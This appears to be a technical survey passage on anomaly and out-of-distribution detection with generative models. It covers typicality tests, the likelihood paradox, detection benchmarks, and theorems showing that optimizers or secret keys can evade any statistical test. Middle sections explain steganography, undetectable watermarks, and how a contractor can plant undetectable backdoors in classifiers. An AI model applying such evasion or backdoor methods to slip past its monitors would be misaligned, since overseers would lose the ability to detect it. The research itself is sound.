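Nothing in probability theory makes the typical set the right set of ordinary samples. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) illustrate this in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* with tosses of a coin biased toward heads. Replacing one sequence in the typical set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable.

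With continuous data there is a further difficulty, because the density of a point depends on how one measures it. If $z = f(x)$ is an invertible change of coordinates in one dimension, then

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Density falls where $f$ stretches the line and rises where $f$ compresses it. In several dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces $f'$.

Suppose the lifetime $x$ of a machine part, in years, has density $e^{-x}$. Then $-\log p(x) = x$, the entropy is 1, and the typicality statistic is $|x - 1|$. A part that lasts 20 years has a statistic of 19, and any reasonable test will flag it, since only two parts in a billion last that long.

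We can also describe each part by the share of parts that fail before it, $u = 1 - e^{-x}$. This number is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere in that range, its entropy is 0, and the typicality statistic is 0 for every part. The test therefore passes every part, including the 20-year part, which has $u = 0.999999998$.

A further change makes the test flag the wrong parts. If we stretch the interval between $u = 0.50$ and $u = 0.51$ to ten times its length and leave the rest unchanged, the density on that interval drops to 0.1. Then $-\log p$ is 2.3 there and 0 elsewhere, while the entropy is 0.02. A test with a 1% false-positive rate now flags exactly the parts that fail between day 253 and day 260, which are ordinary, and still passes the part that lasted 20 years. In all three cases, the measurements contain the same information and the tester knows the density perfectly.

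In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) proved that, in any number of dimensions, an invertible change of a single coordinate can make the density equal to almost any positive, continuous score for the points of the space. They argue that a good anomaly detector, given unlimited data, should give the same result in any coordinates, and neither density thresholds nor typicality tests do.

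Le Lan and Dinh proved that, in two or more dimensions, the problem remains even if the data must have a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, after the change. They first map the data to a uniform distribution, where they can rotate the inside of a small ball without changing the density. They choose an ordinary point and an anomalous one on opposite sides of the ball's center, at the same distance from it. The rotation is a half turn at that distance and decreases to zero at the ball's edge, so the two points change places. Mapping everything back restores the original distribution, but the two points have exchanged densities.

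The argument is weaker when there is a reason to use particular coordinates. Stable Diffusion's network learned from noise that is Gaussian in one particular coordinate system, so the norm in that system affects its pictures. Pixel values and activations are more arbitrary coordinates. The Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, but not under a nonlinear one. Text has probabilities instead of densities, and relabeling the outcomes doesn't affect them, but Le Lan and Dinh note that how text is divided into tokens does.

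### No test works against every alternative

Changing the statistic doesn't remove the problem either. Zhang and colleagues proved that for any statistic computed from a single sample, there is another distribution that the test detects no better than chance. They assumed only that the statistic's value does not determine the sample.

The proof constructs the undetectable distribution by drawing a value of the statistic with its usual frequency, then choosing a sample with that value in an unusual way. The statistic then has the same distribution as it does for ordinary samples, so the test flags the new samples exactly as often. This also defeats any batch test that uses only the values of the statistic.

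One of their examples takes two independent standard Gaussian numbers and flips the sign of the second whenever the signs differ. This changes neither the pair's distance from the origin nor its density under the reference distribution, so a density threshold and a typicality test both perform at chance.

An optimizer would also produce this distribution if its score counted pairs with matching signs and it could only flip signs. The divergence is $\log 2$ per pair, or 5,678 nats over all 8,192 pairs of neighboring numbers in Stable Diffusion's starting noise. That is about 21 times the divergence at which the norm test catches half of all shifted vectors. Yet the norm test has no power here, and each of the 16,384 numbers still follows a standard Gaussian on its own.

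Theorists have reached a similar conclusion about learning a detector from examples. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites theorems showing that no general learning guarantee exists for out-of-distribution detection without assumptions about the distributions.

Zhang and colleagues disagree with Le Lan and Dinh about how much such results explain. Zhang and colleagues consider it implausible that the true distribution of animal and vehicle photographs could produce a house number. If it can't, house numbers have zero density under that distribution, a perfect model would detect them all, and the failures on image benchmarks come from errors in the learned models. Le Lan and Dinh are skeptical, since even a trace of Gaussian noise in the pictures would give every image some density under both distributions.

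Zhang and colleagues show that no test of single samples can perfectly separate two distributions that overlap. Such overlap is much less doubtful for optimized samples, because best-of-n can only return something that the reference distribution produced, and Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere.

### When the tester has to learn the reference distribution

So far we have assumed that the tester knows $P$ exactly. For photographs, text and activations, the tester has to estimate $P$, and the estimate's typical set can be very different from that of $P$.

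Laine and Tomlin tested this on artificial 100-dimensional data drawn from a mixture of 20 well-separated Gaussian clusters. They gave the learned model the same mathematical form as the true distribution, so a perfect fit was possible. In five training runs from random starting points, the model used only about 12 of its 20 clusters, and those stretched across the gaps between the real clusters. Nearly all real samples fell inside the learned typical set, but only about 40% of samples from the learned models were typical under the true distribution.

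They trace this to the usual training objective, which maximizes the probability of the training data. It penalizes a model heavily for giving real data too little probability, but only indirectly for giving probability to places where no data occur. An optimizer that searches for inputs the test will accept can end up in those places. Laine and Tomlin propose training several models and flagging a sample if it is atypical under any of them, because different models tend to give probability to different places without data.

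Even a very small error in a model can make impossible outcomes more probable than real ones. Zhang and colleagues consider a distribution that is uniform over a million outcomes, and a model that moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 outcomes that never occur. Each impossible outcome then has a slightly higher probability than any real one. The average log-probability of real data falls by only 0.01 nats, so the model would score almost perfectly on the usual measure of fit, and 99% of its samples would look right. With 100 impossible outcomes, moving just 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the average falls by only 0.0001 nats.

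### More directions than statistics

A tester can use many statistics at once, but samples can move in far more directions than those statistics measure. Zhang and colleagues liken a statistic to a one-dimensional projection of the data, which cannot show every difference between two high-dimensional distributions.

At any sample, a smooth statistic has a gradient, the direction in which it increases fastest. A small move at right angles to the gradient leaves the statistic unchanged to first order. The gradients of $k$ statistics span at most $k$ dimensions, so for a sample with $d$ coordinates, there are at least $d - k$ independent directions in which a small move leaves all $k$ statistics unchanged to first order.

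Suppose a tester computes 100 statistics of Stable Diffusion's starting noise, which has 16,384 dimensions. An informed optimizer, one that knows the test and tries to pass it, can take the gradient of its score and remove the part that would change those statistics. If the score is unrelated to the statistics, that part accounts for about 100/16,384, or 0.6%, of the gradient's squared length. Removing it makes the score rise only 0.3% more slowly per unit of distance moved.

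This count is valid only for small steps. A long straight move still raises the norm, so the optimizer has to keep correcting its direction, as Gilmer and colleagues did on their spheres. The count also fails if the score depends on something the tester measures. If brightness is the only property of a picture that an optimizer can exploit, a test of brightness may be enough to detect the optimization.

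*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a vector that the typicality test misses but one more statistic would detect. The vector repeats the two coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius $\sqrt2$. With 16,384 entries, its norm is exactly 128, so it passes the typicality test. But the product of each entry and the one two places later averages 1. For ordinary noise, this average has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/128, so a test of this autocorrelation would flag the vector at 128 standard deviations.

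To run that test, the tester has to know which entries to compare. If an optimizer instead matched the signs of secretly chosen pairs of entries, the tester would have to consider 134 million possible pairs, which a computer could do with a few dozen samples. If the hidden rule involved the product of three signs, there would be 733 billion possible triples, and the number grows steeply with the size of the groups.

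### Selection that only a key can reveal

Cryptographers have studied hidden patterns of this kind for decades. In 1998, Christian Cachin gave an information-theoretic definition of secure steganography, the practice of concealing a message in innocent-looking material. He measured security by the KL divergence between the distributions of material without and with a hidden message. If the divergence is zero, no test can have power above its false-positive rate.

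The divergence can be zero even if the message determines a large part of the sample. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a secret list of 16,384 coin flips. The sender writes the message as a string of plus and minus signs, reverses each sign for which the coin landed heads, and uses the results as the signs of the entries in a Gaussian noise vector. To anyone without the list, the signs are indistinguishable from fair coin flips, and the vector is exactly Gaussian whatever the message. The receiver undoes the reversals and reads all 16,384 bits.

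The guarantee requires a fresh list for every vector. Gaussian Shading, a method for watermarking generated pictures, starts every picture from noise with the same secret pattern of signs. Each picture by itself has the correct distribution, but *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) reports that an ordinary image classifier learned to recognize the watermarked pictures perfectly.

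Their own watermark slightly weakens Cachin's guarantee so that it can reuse its key safely. Detecting it without the key is possible in principle, but no efficient algorithm should be able to do so. The key describes a secret collection of small groups of entries. For each picture, a pseudorandom code generates a new string of signs for the entries, in which the product of the signs within a group usually has a prescribed value. The absolute values come from ordinary Gaussian noise. Someone with the key can detect the watermark by estimating the noise behind a picture and checking whether more of the products have their prescribed values than chance would explain.

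The norm depends only on the absolute values, so its distribution is exactly the usual one. For tests that use the signs, Gunn and colleagues argue by reduction. Suppose an efficient algorithm could tell watermarked pictures from ordinary ones. Then one could take any string of signs, attach Gaussian absolute values, generate a picture and run the algorithm on it. This would distinguish the code's strings from random ones, which contradicts the assumption that the code is pseudorandom. The argument covers any test that runs in time polynomial in the number of entries, including tests on large batches.

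They also trained a classifier on 7,500 watermarked and 7,500 ordinary pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. It eventually memorized the training pictures but did no better than chance (50%) on new ones. The same classifier learned to detect every other watermark they tried. With the key, their detector found all the watermarks in unaltered pictures at a false-positive rate of 1%. The key alone explains the difference, since anyone can estimate a picture's starting noise by running a diffusion model backward, as *Reject and Report* (2026) points out.

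The proof holds only for suitable parameters, and Gunn and colleagues warn that the ones they used fall outside its bounds. They used groups of three in most experiments and say that fast attacks exist for groups of two. Cryptographers are also still testing this family of codes. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) cites a cryptanalysis that Tianrui Wang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026.

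The designer of a watermark can choose any pattern, including one that looks random to everybody else, whereas an optimizer searching for an exploit has to produce samples that score well, and those need not look random. Watermarks therefore prove that a heavily selected sample can pass every practical test, but an optimizer may have no way to produce samples that both pass and score highly.

### Backdoors that nobody can find by inspection

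An attacker who trains the model has more freedom, because they can choose which inputs will exploit it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a dishonest contractor who delivers a classifier that works normally, except that a small secret change to almost any input alters the classifier's answer.

The paper gives two main constructions. One works for any kind of model and uses digital signatures, which software uses to prove who issued a message. It hides the backdoor from anyone who can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The other hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a specific method called random Fourier features. That method passes the input through a large matrix of random Gaussian numbers, then trains a simple classifier on the result. The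 contractor replaces the matrix with one that looks Gaussian but has a hidden structure.

The rows of the matrix cluster in thin, evenly spaced layers along one secret direction and follow a normal bell curve in every perpendicular direction. Cryptographers call this distribution Gaussian pancakes because of the layers. An inspector who knew the direction would see the layers, and one with unlimited time could find them by trying every direction. The backdoor's security depends on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell the layered distribution from a true Gaussian. Telling them apart is called the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem, and *CLUE-MARK* (2024) uses it to watermark diffusion noise.

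Theorists have good reasons to believe CLWE is hard. Bruna and colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that researchers have tried for decades to solve efficiently, without success. Later work connected CLWE to a standard cryptographic problem without requiring a quantum computer. These results apply as the dimension grows and don't guarantee that CLWE is hard at any particular size.

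In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the white-box version with ordinary scientific software (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*). The backdoored classifier was right 68.8% of the time, against 68.4% for a clean one. With suitable parameters, the secret change altered 99.8% of its answers, while a random change of the same kind altered about half. Six statistical checks of the weights and outputs showed no significant difference between the two models.

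The six checks are weak evidence of undetectability. Collins and colleagues repeated them on two clean models and again found no difference, but this only shows that the checks don't raise false alarms. Showing that the checks can detect a backdoor would require running them on a model with a backdoor known to be detectable. The inputs also had at most 128 dimensions, and Collins and colleagues warn against treating these sizes as cryptographically meaningful.

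The theorem also covers only the model, not inputs carrying the secret change, so a typicality test on inputs might still catch them. Collins and colleagues note that an attacker adds the same vector each time they use the backdoor, which could leave a pattern in the operator's logs. Goldwasser and colleagues also propose that the operator add random noise to each input to disrupt any secret change without having to detect it.

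### Detection and robust classification

An input test would be useful even if it caught only changes, up to some size $\epsilon$, that make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that building such a test is about as hard as building a classifier that attackers can't fool.

Suppose a detector labels some input $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that never rejects an input and correctly labels every input within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. Given an altered input $\hat x$, the classifier runs the detector and uses its label if the detector accepts $\hat x$. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for any input that the detector accepts and uses the detector's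 label for that input.

The search always succeeds, because the original $x$ is within range and the detector accepts it. It may find some other input $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

Since $x'$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$ and the detector accepted it, its label must be correct. Engineers use the same idea to repair garbled messages, because a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

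The construction also works in reverse, so detection at a distance $\epsilon$ and classification at $\epsilon/2$ are equivalent apart from computing time. A classifier built from a detector has to search a neighborhood for an input that the detector accepts. This search is generally intractable when the detector is a neural network, so the classifier is impractical. A good detector might therefore be feasible even where an efficient robust classifier is not. Tramèr says that hardness results based on computing time do not carry over to detectors.

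Limits on robust classifiers that come from geometry or a shortage of data do carry over to detectors. If no classifier can withstand changes of a certain size, however long it computes, no detector can withstand changes twice that size. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, and so uses this result to check whether published detectors are plausible. Most failed the check. The result applies only when the measure of a change's size obeys the triangle inequality, which excludes stickers and other patches measured by the area they cover.

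### When the tester can guess the optimizer

Most of these results describe the worst case. A proof that an undetectable distribution exists does not show how often a real optimizer will produce it. A fixed optimizer, which ignores the test, will evade it only if the score being optimized happens to favor samples with ordinary statistics.

A tester who can guess the score, or the optimizer's usual methods, can use the likelihood ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ instead. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio does not depend on the coordinates. If the guess is correct, no other test has more power at the same false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues infer from this that a deliberately wrong model, with density proportional to $P(x)/Q(x)$, can detect $Q$ better than a perfect model of the reference distribution.

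The sign-matching optimizer is easy to catch this way. In ordinary noise, about 4,096 of the 8,192 neighboring pairs have matching signs, with a standard deviation of 45. After optimization they all match, so the count in a single sample is 90 standard deviations above the mean, while the norm test shows no deviation.

Guessing the wrong method can leave the tester with a weaker test, because a test that gains power against one alternative loses it against another. Even a correct guess doesn't help against a cryptographic disguise, which is secure even if the tester knows everything except the key. Tramèr's reduction assumes a detector that must handle every change up to a given size. A tester who needs to catch just one known attack program has an easier problem, but only while attackers keep using that program.

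## Benchmarks on foreign data that nobody optimized

Most experiments with typicality tests involve no optimizer. Researchers train a generative model on one collection of images and check whether a test flags images from a different collection. These experiments measure how well the tests work when the tester has to learn the reference distribution from data. They began with the discovery that image models can assign far higher density to foreign images than to the images they were trained on.

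### House numbers with too much density

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed the model's density, called the likelihood, at CIFAR-10 photographs held out from training and at images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. Likelihood is usually reported in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. The held-out CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, while the house numbers averaged 2.39.

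An image in either collection has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so the difference per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Glow's density at a typical house-number image is therefore around $2^{3300}$ times its density at a typical photograph like those it was trained on. Yet none of the images Glow generates look like house numbers.

The same thing happened with PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and with variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. It also happened when Glow was trained on FashionMNIST, which contains gray pictures of clothing, and tested on the handwritten digits of MNIST. But a Glow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood. The problem, which researchers call the likelihood paradox, arises mainly when the foreign images are simpler than the training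 images.

Newer models, such as those trained with flow matching, have the same problem. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained one on CIFAR-10 and treated low likelihood as the sign of a foreign image. The AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.105, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Tabular data seems to be less affected, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) discusses why.

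### The typicality test step by step

A two-sided test can flag a likelihood for being too high. The 2019 test of Nalisnick and colleagues takes a batch of $M$ images that are assumed to share a source, and works as follows:

1. Average $-\log p(x)$ over the training images. This is the entropy estimate $\hat H$.
2. Compute the same average for the batch and take its distance from the estimate:
$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(\tilde x_m) - \hat H\right|$$
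3. Draw 50 batches of $M$ images, with replacement, from 5,000 ordinary images held out of training, and compute $\hat\epsilon$ for each. The 99th percentile of these values is the threshold.
4. Flag the new batch if its $\hat\epsilon$ exceeds the threshold.

Nalisnick and colleagues found that the test worked better when they estimated a model's entropy by averaging over training images than over images the model generated, which is the more obvious method. With Glow trained on clothing, the version based on training images flagged 69% of batches of 10 images from NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, and 100% of batches of 25. The version based on generated images flagged no batches of either size. So the test that works better in practice measures distance from the average likelihood of real images, which can differ from the average over the model's own typical set.

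The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged. The last column is the false-positive rate at $M = 25$.

| Model and training images | Foreign images | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ | Ordinary batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% | 1% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
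| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% | 4% |

PixelCNN's likelihoods for letters and for clothing have almost the same distribution, so no test that uses only those likelihoods could separate the two much better than the typicality test, which at $M = 25$ flagged letters less often than clothing. Nalisnick and colleagues also ran a test that compares the gradients of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels. It flagged every batch of ten letter images, which shows that the model did contain the missing information. The gradient test was worse than the typicality test at detecting digits, flagging 59% of batches of 25 when the typicality test flagged all of them.

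The test did poorly in two other cases. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, even at $M = 150$. CIFAR-100 draws its photographs from the same original source as CIFAR-10 but has a hundred categories instead of ten. With Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the training average than the average likelihood of new faces was. Any threshold low enough to flag the CIFAR images would also have flagged the faces.

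A standard t-test on the likelihoods did about as well as the typicality test in almost every case. The likelihoods seem to matter much more than how one sets the threshold.

### Distance from the Gaussian shell

Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that converts an image $x$ into a noise vector $z$ of the same size. Training pushes the noise toward a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood is the sum of two terms:

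$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(z) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term depends only on the norm of $z$, and the second measures how much the network stretches or compresses space near the image. In the annulus test, a tester drops the second term and checks whether the norm is close to $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values.

Its results were erratic. With Glow trained on clothing, it flagged 0% of digit batches at $M = 25$, while the typicality test flagged all of them. It flagged 96% of two-image batches of letters, against 8% for the typicality test. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 35% of house-number batches at $M = 25$.

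The 2018 experiments help explain the weak result on house numbers. In that Glow model, the first term was only slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, and the house numbers' excess likelihood came from the second term, which the annulus test ignores. But house numbers still had the higher likelihood when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow in which the second term is the same for every image, so that term isn't the root cause of the paradox.

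Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, got different results when they tested single images with another flow, ResFlow. The annulus test had an AUROC of 0.93 for house numbers when the model was trained on CIFAR-10, but only 0.006 for clothing when it was trained on digits. In the second case, a random clothing image was nearer to the shell than a random digit more than 99% of the time.

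A trained flow maps real images to noise that is only roughly Gaussian, and the deviations differ between flows. Stable Diffusion's starting noise is exactly Gaussian, so the annulus test's failures are weak evidence about how well a norm test would work on it.

### Why single images are hard

Averaging over a batch of $M$ images shrinks the random variation in the average by a factor of $\sqrt M$. We can estimate the effect on house numbers by treating the log-likelihoods of both collections as bell curves of equal width. Under this assumption, flagging 42% of pairs at a 1% false-positive rate means that the mean log-likelihood of house numbers is 1.7 standard deviations from that of photographs. With the same shift, the test would flag 99.7% of batches of ten, close to the reported 100%, but only 18% of single images.

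Batches help only if everything in them is foreign. By the same calculation, a batch with one house number and nine ordinary photographs would be flagged about 2% of the time. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, objected to the typicality test partly for this reason, since practical systems need a decision about each input. They also proved a bound that shows where the difficulty comes from. If $P$ is the true distribution and $q$ is the learned model, then

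$$\Pr(\text{ordinary batch falls outside the typical set}) \le \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,q)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\mathrm{Var}_P[\log q(x)]\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Training makes the first term in the brackets small but does nothing directly about the variance. At $M = 1$ there is no averaging to reduce the variance, so the tester needs a wide tolerance to avoid false alarms, and many foreign images fit inside it.

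A single sample of biased coin flips or Gaussian noise has many independent parts, so its log-probability is already an average over a large batch. But the pixels of a photograph depend on one another. Even among ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, a plane in a clear sky has a much higher likelihood than a frog in the grass. Wang and colleagues point out that no known concentration result covers distributions like those of natural images.

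The bell-curve estimate of 18% may be too high. When Bomatter and colleagues pooled CIFAR-10 photographs with images of house numbers, CIFAR-10 had both the highest and the lowest likelihoods. Most of the 150 images with the highest typicality scores were CIFAR-10 photographs, typically simple ones with plain backgrounds. A threshold that flags only those 150 images would flag more than 0.75% of the 10,000 photographs and less than 0.3% of the 26,032 house numbers. Although the test's AUROC was 0.79, at a strict threshold it does worse than flagging images at random.

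### Explanations of the paradox

One explanation for the high likelihood of house numbers is that they are simple and repetitive, so their entropy is low. The average of $-\log P$ over samples from a foreign distribution $Q$ is $H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. A model that fits ordinary images well therefore gives foreign images a higher average log-likelihood whenever their entropy is lower by more than the KL divergence.

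Kim and Yoon tested this by adding faint random noise to the house numbers and leaving the CIFAR-10 photographs unchanged. The noise raises the entropy of the house numbers without making them look any more like animals or vehicles. As the noise increased, the AUROC of plain likelihood rose from near 0 to near 1, with most of the change occurring by a standard deviation of about 0.01. At some noise level, the average likelihood of the house numbers must have matched that of ordinary photographs, and a typicality test on a large batch would not have flagged them.

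*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can give images a high density and still never generate them. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a very thin region can have an enormous density while holding almost no probability. The paper's example is a three-dimensional model that mixes two Gaussians, one shaped like a pancake and the other like a needle. If both are one unit wide in their long directions and a billionth of a unit thick in the others, and the needle has a millionth of the total probability, the density at the center of the needle is a thousand times that at the center of the pancake. A million samples would still contain only about one point from the needle.

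On this account, simple images lie in needle-like regions, where the model lets an image vary in only a few directions. The number of these directions is the local intrinsic dimension. Zhang and colleagues instead blamed errors in the learned models, but Kamkari and colleagues argue against this. They found that a flow trained on clothing gave its own generated pictures a lower likelihood than digits, and a model can't be a poor fit to its own samples. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the errors Zhang and colleagues had in mind can be tiny.

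The paradox also occurs without neural networks. Wang and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the pixels of CIFAR-10, and its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.02 for detecting images of house numbers.

### Corrections to the likelihood

Several methods still score images by likelihood but try to remove the advantage that simple images have. The input-complexity correction compares the number of bits an image needs under the model with the size of its compressed file, usually a PNG. Simple images make small files, so the correction counts against them. Likelihood ratios replace the compressor with a second model, trained on distorted images, that is supposed to capture only background and texture.

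How well these corrections work depends heavily on the underlying model. With models trained on faces and tested on house numbers, the complexity correction had an AUROC of 1.00 in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, 0.80 in Kim and Yoon's and 0.08 in Bomatter and colleagues'. Kamkari and colleagues also found that the corrections make detection worse where plain likelihood already works. With a flow trained on house numbers, plain likelihood detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.987. The complexity correction lowered this to 0.771, and the likelihood ratio lowered it to 0.302. They suspect that the designers fitted these methods to the well-known failures, since papers often leave out the easy dataset pairs.

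Another proposal is to train several models and penalize images on which their likelihoods disagree. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce its published success with Glow. Bomatter and colleagues tried it with five flow-matching models and got an AUROC of 0.332 for house numbers, because the models disagreed about as much on ordinary photographs as on foreign ones.

DoSE, a method from Morningstar and colleagues, measures several statistics of each image and estimates how common each value is among training images. For a flow, the statistics are the likelihood and its two component terms. An image is suspicious if its values are rare, whether high or low. This extends the typicality test to more statistics, but it barely helped in Bomatter and colleagues' comparison, where its AUROC for house numbers was 0.80, against 0.79 for the typicality test.

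Kamkari and colleagues flag an image if its likelihood is below one threshold, or if its likelihood is high but its local intrinsic dimension is below another. In a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to the noise noticeably changes the image. The AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.063 to 0.936. The higher figure is somewhat optimistic, because for each false-positive rate they chose the pair of thresholds that catches the most foreign images. An operator with no foreign images to test on wouldn't know which pair to choose.

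### Looking for leftover patterns

Wang and colleagues stopped using the likelihood altogether. Their white-noise test predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and keeps the prediction errors, rescaled to have unit variance. If the predictor has learned the correlations in ordinary images, the errors for an ordinary image are uncorrelated, like white noise. A foreign image has different correlations, and some of them remain in the errors. The test adds up the squared correlations between errors at various distances, or lags, along the sequence:

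$$Q = d\sum_{l} \hat\rho_l^2$$

Here $\hat\rho_l$ is the correlation between errors $l$ places apart. For white noise, each lag adds about 1 to the sum. With $d = 3{,}072$, a correlation of just 0.1 adds about 31, so the test can work on a single image. Wang and colleagues include only the lags that link pixels in the same column, since the others mostly add noise.

The simplest version, which uses a linear predictor, separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.95. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a test that takes little compute, but it also shows a weakness in the benchmark. A linear predictor cannot recognize animals or vehicles, so the two collections must differ in low-level texture, and a detector can score well without responding to what the pictures show.

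To check this, Wang and colleagues kept CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and took the foreign images from CIFAR-100 categories that have no counterpart in it. The linear version's score fell to 0.60, while a version that first passed the images through a VAE scored 0.80 to 0.84. They then used synthetic pictures with even smaller differences in texture, and no test was consistently best. They suggest designing tests for particular problems, which fits the theorem that every statistic fails to detect some alternative.

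Bomatter and colleagues' method, SITN, looks for patterns in noise instead. It runs a flow-matching model backward from an image to a noise vector, whose 3,072 entries should look like independent draws from the same bell curve. One statistic compares the distribution of the entries with a bell curve, and another looks for dominant frequencies, a sign that the entries are correlated. SITN converts both statistics to percentiles among held-out ordinary images and uses the larger percentile as the image's score. Its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.946.

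SITN has trouble with plain backgrounds, which leave visible patches in the noise even when the image is ordinary. Its guarantee on false positives is also loose. With 5,000 held-out images and a nominal rate of 1%, the proven upper bound on the true rate is about 16%, with 95% confidence. In the paper's experiments, the actual rate stayed close to the nominal one.

Other scores use diffusion models. One method adds noise to an image, has the model remove it, and measures how much the picture has changed. In Kamkari and colleagues' experiments, its AUROC for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 was 0.876. Another method follows the path between an image and its noise and measures how fast the path changes and how sharply it bends. Its developers compared CIFAR-10 with CelebA, whose pictures are larger. Bomatter and colleagues report that the AUROC was 0.999 when the developers enlarged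 the CIFAR-10 pictures to match, but 0.502 when they shrank the CelebA pictures instead. The score had been detecting the blur caused by enlargement.

### Where single-image detection stands

The table collects AUROCs for single images. The first collection in each heading is the training data and the second is the foreign data.

| Score | Experiments by | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
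|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Typicality | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| DoSE | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| SITN | Bomatter and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| White noise, linear predictor | Wang and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.67 | not tested |
| White noise, neural predictor | Wang and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.97 | not tested |
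| Likelihood and dimension, flow | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Diffusion reconstruction | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Similarity to training images | Kim and Yoon | over 0.99 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Comparisons between studies are rough, particularly for CelebA, because researchers crop and resize the faces differently. Even so, progress since 2020 looks modest. SITN needs a neural network that takes about 20 hours to train, yet it scores nearly the same as the linear white-noise test.

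A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can also miss many foreign images at a low false-positive rate. If the scores of ordinary and foreign images follow bell curves of equal width, SITN would detect about 48% of images of house numbers and about 4% of images of faces at a 1% false-positive rate.

The method in the last row of the table uses outside knowledge. Kim and Yoon took a network trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and compared its features for a new image with those for the training images. They had meant to use this similarity to decide how much noise to add to each image before computing its likelihood under a flow. The combination worked well, but the similarity alone did slightly better on five of the ten pairs of collections and about as well on the other five. When they replaced each image with pure noise of the chosen strength, the results hardly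 changed, so the flow contributed little on these benchmarks. But in a simulation with a much less informative similarity score, the flow raised the AUROC from about 0.76 to about 0.81.

Some researchers still test batches. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) uses a model made of many small parts whose likelihoods can be computed exactly, and compares batches on all of those likelihoods instead of a single total.

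### Foreign images and optimized images

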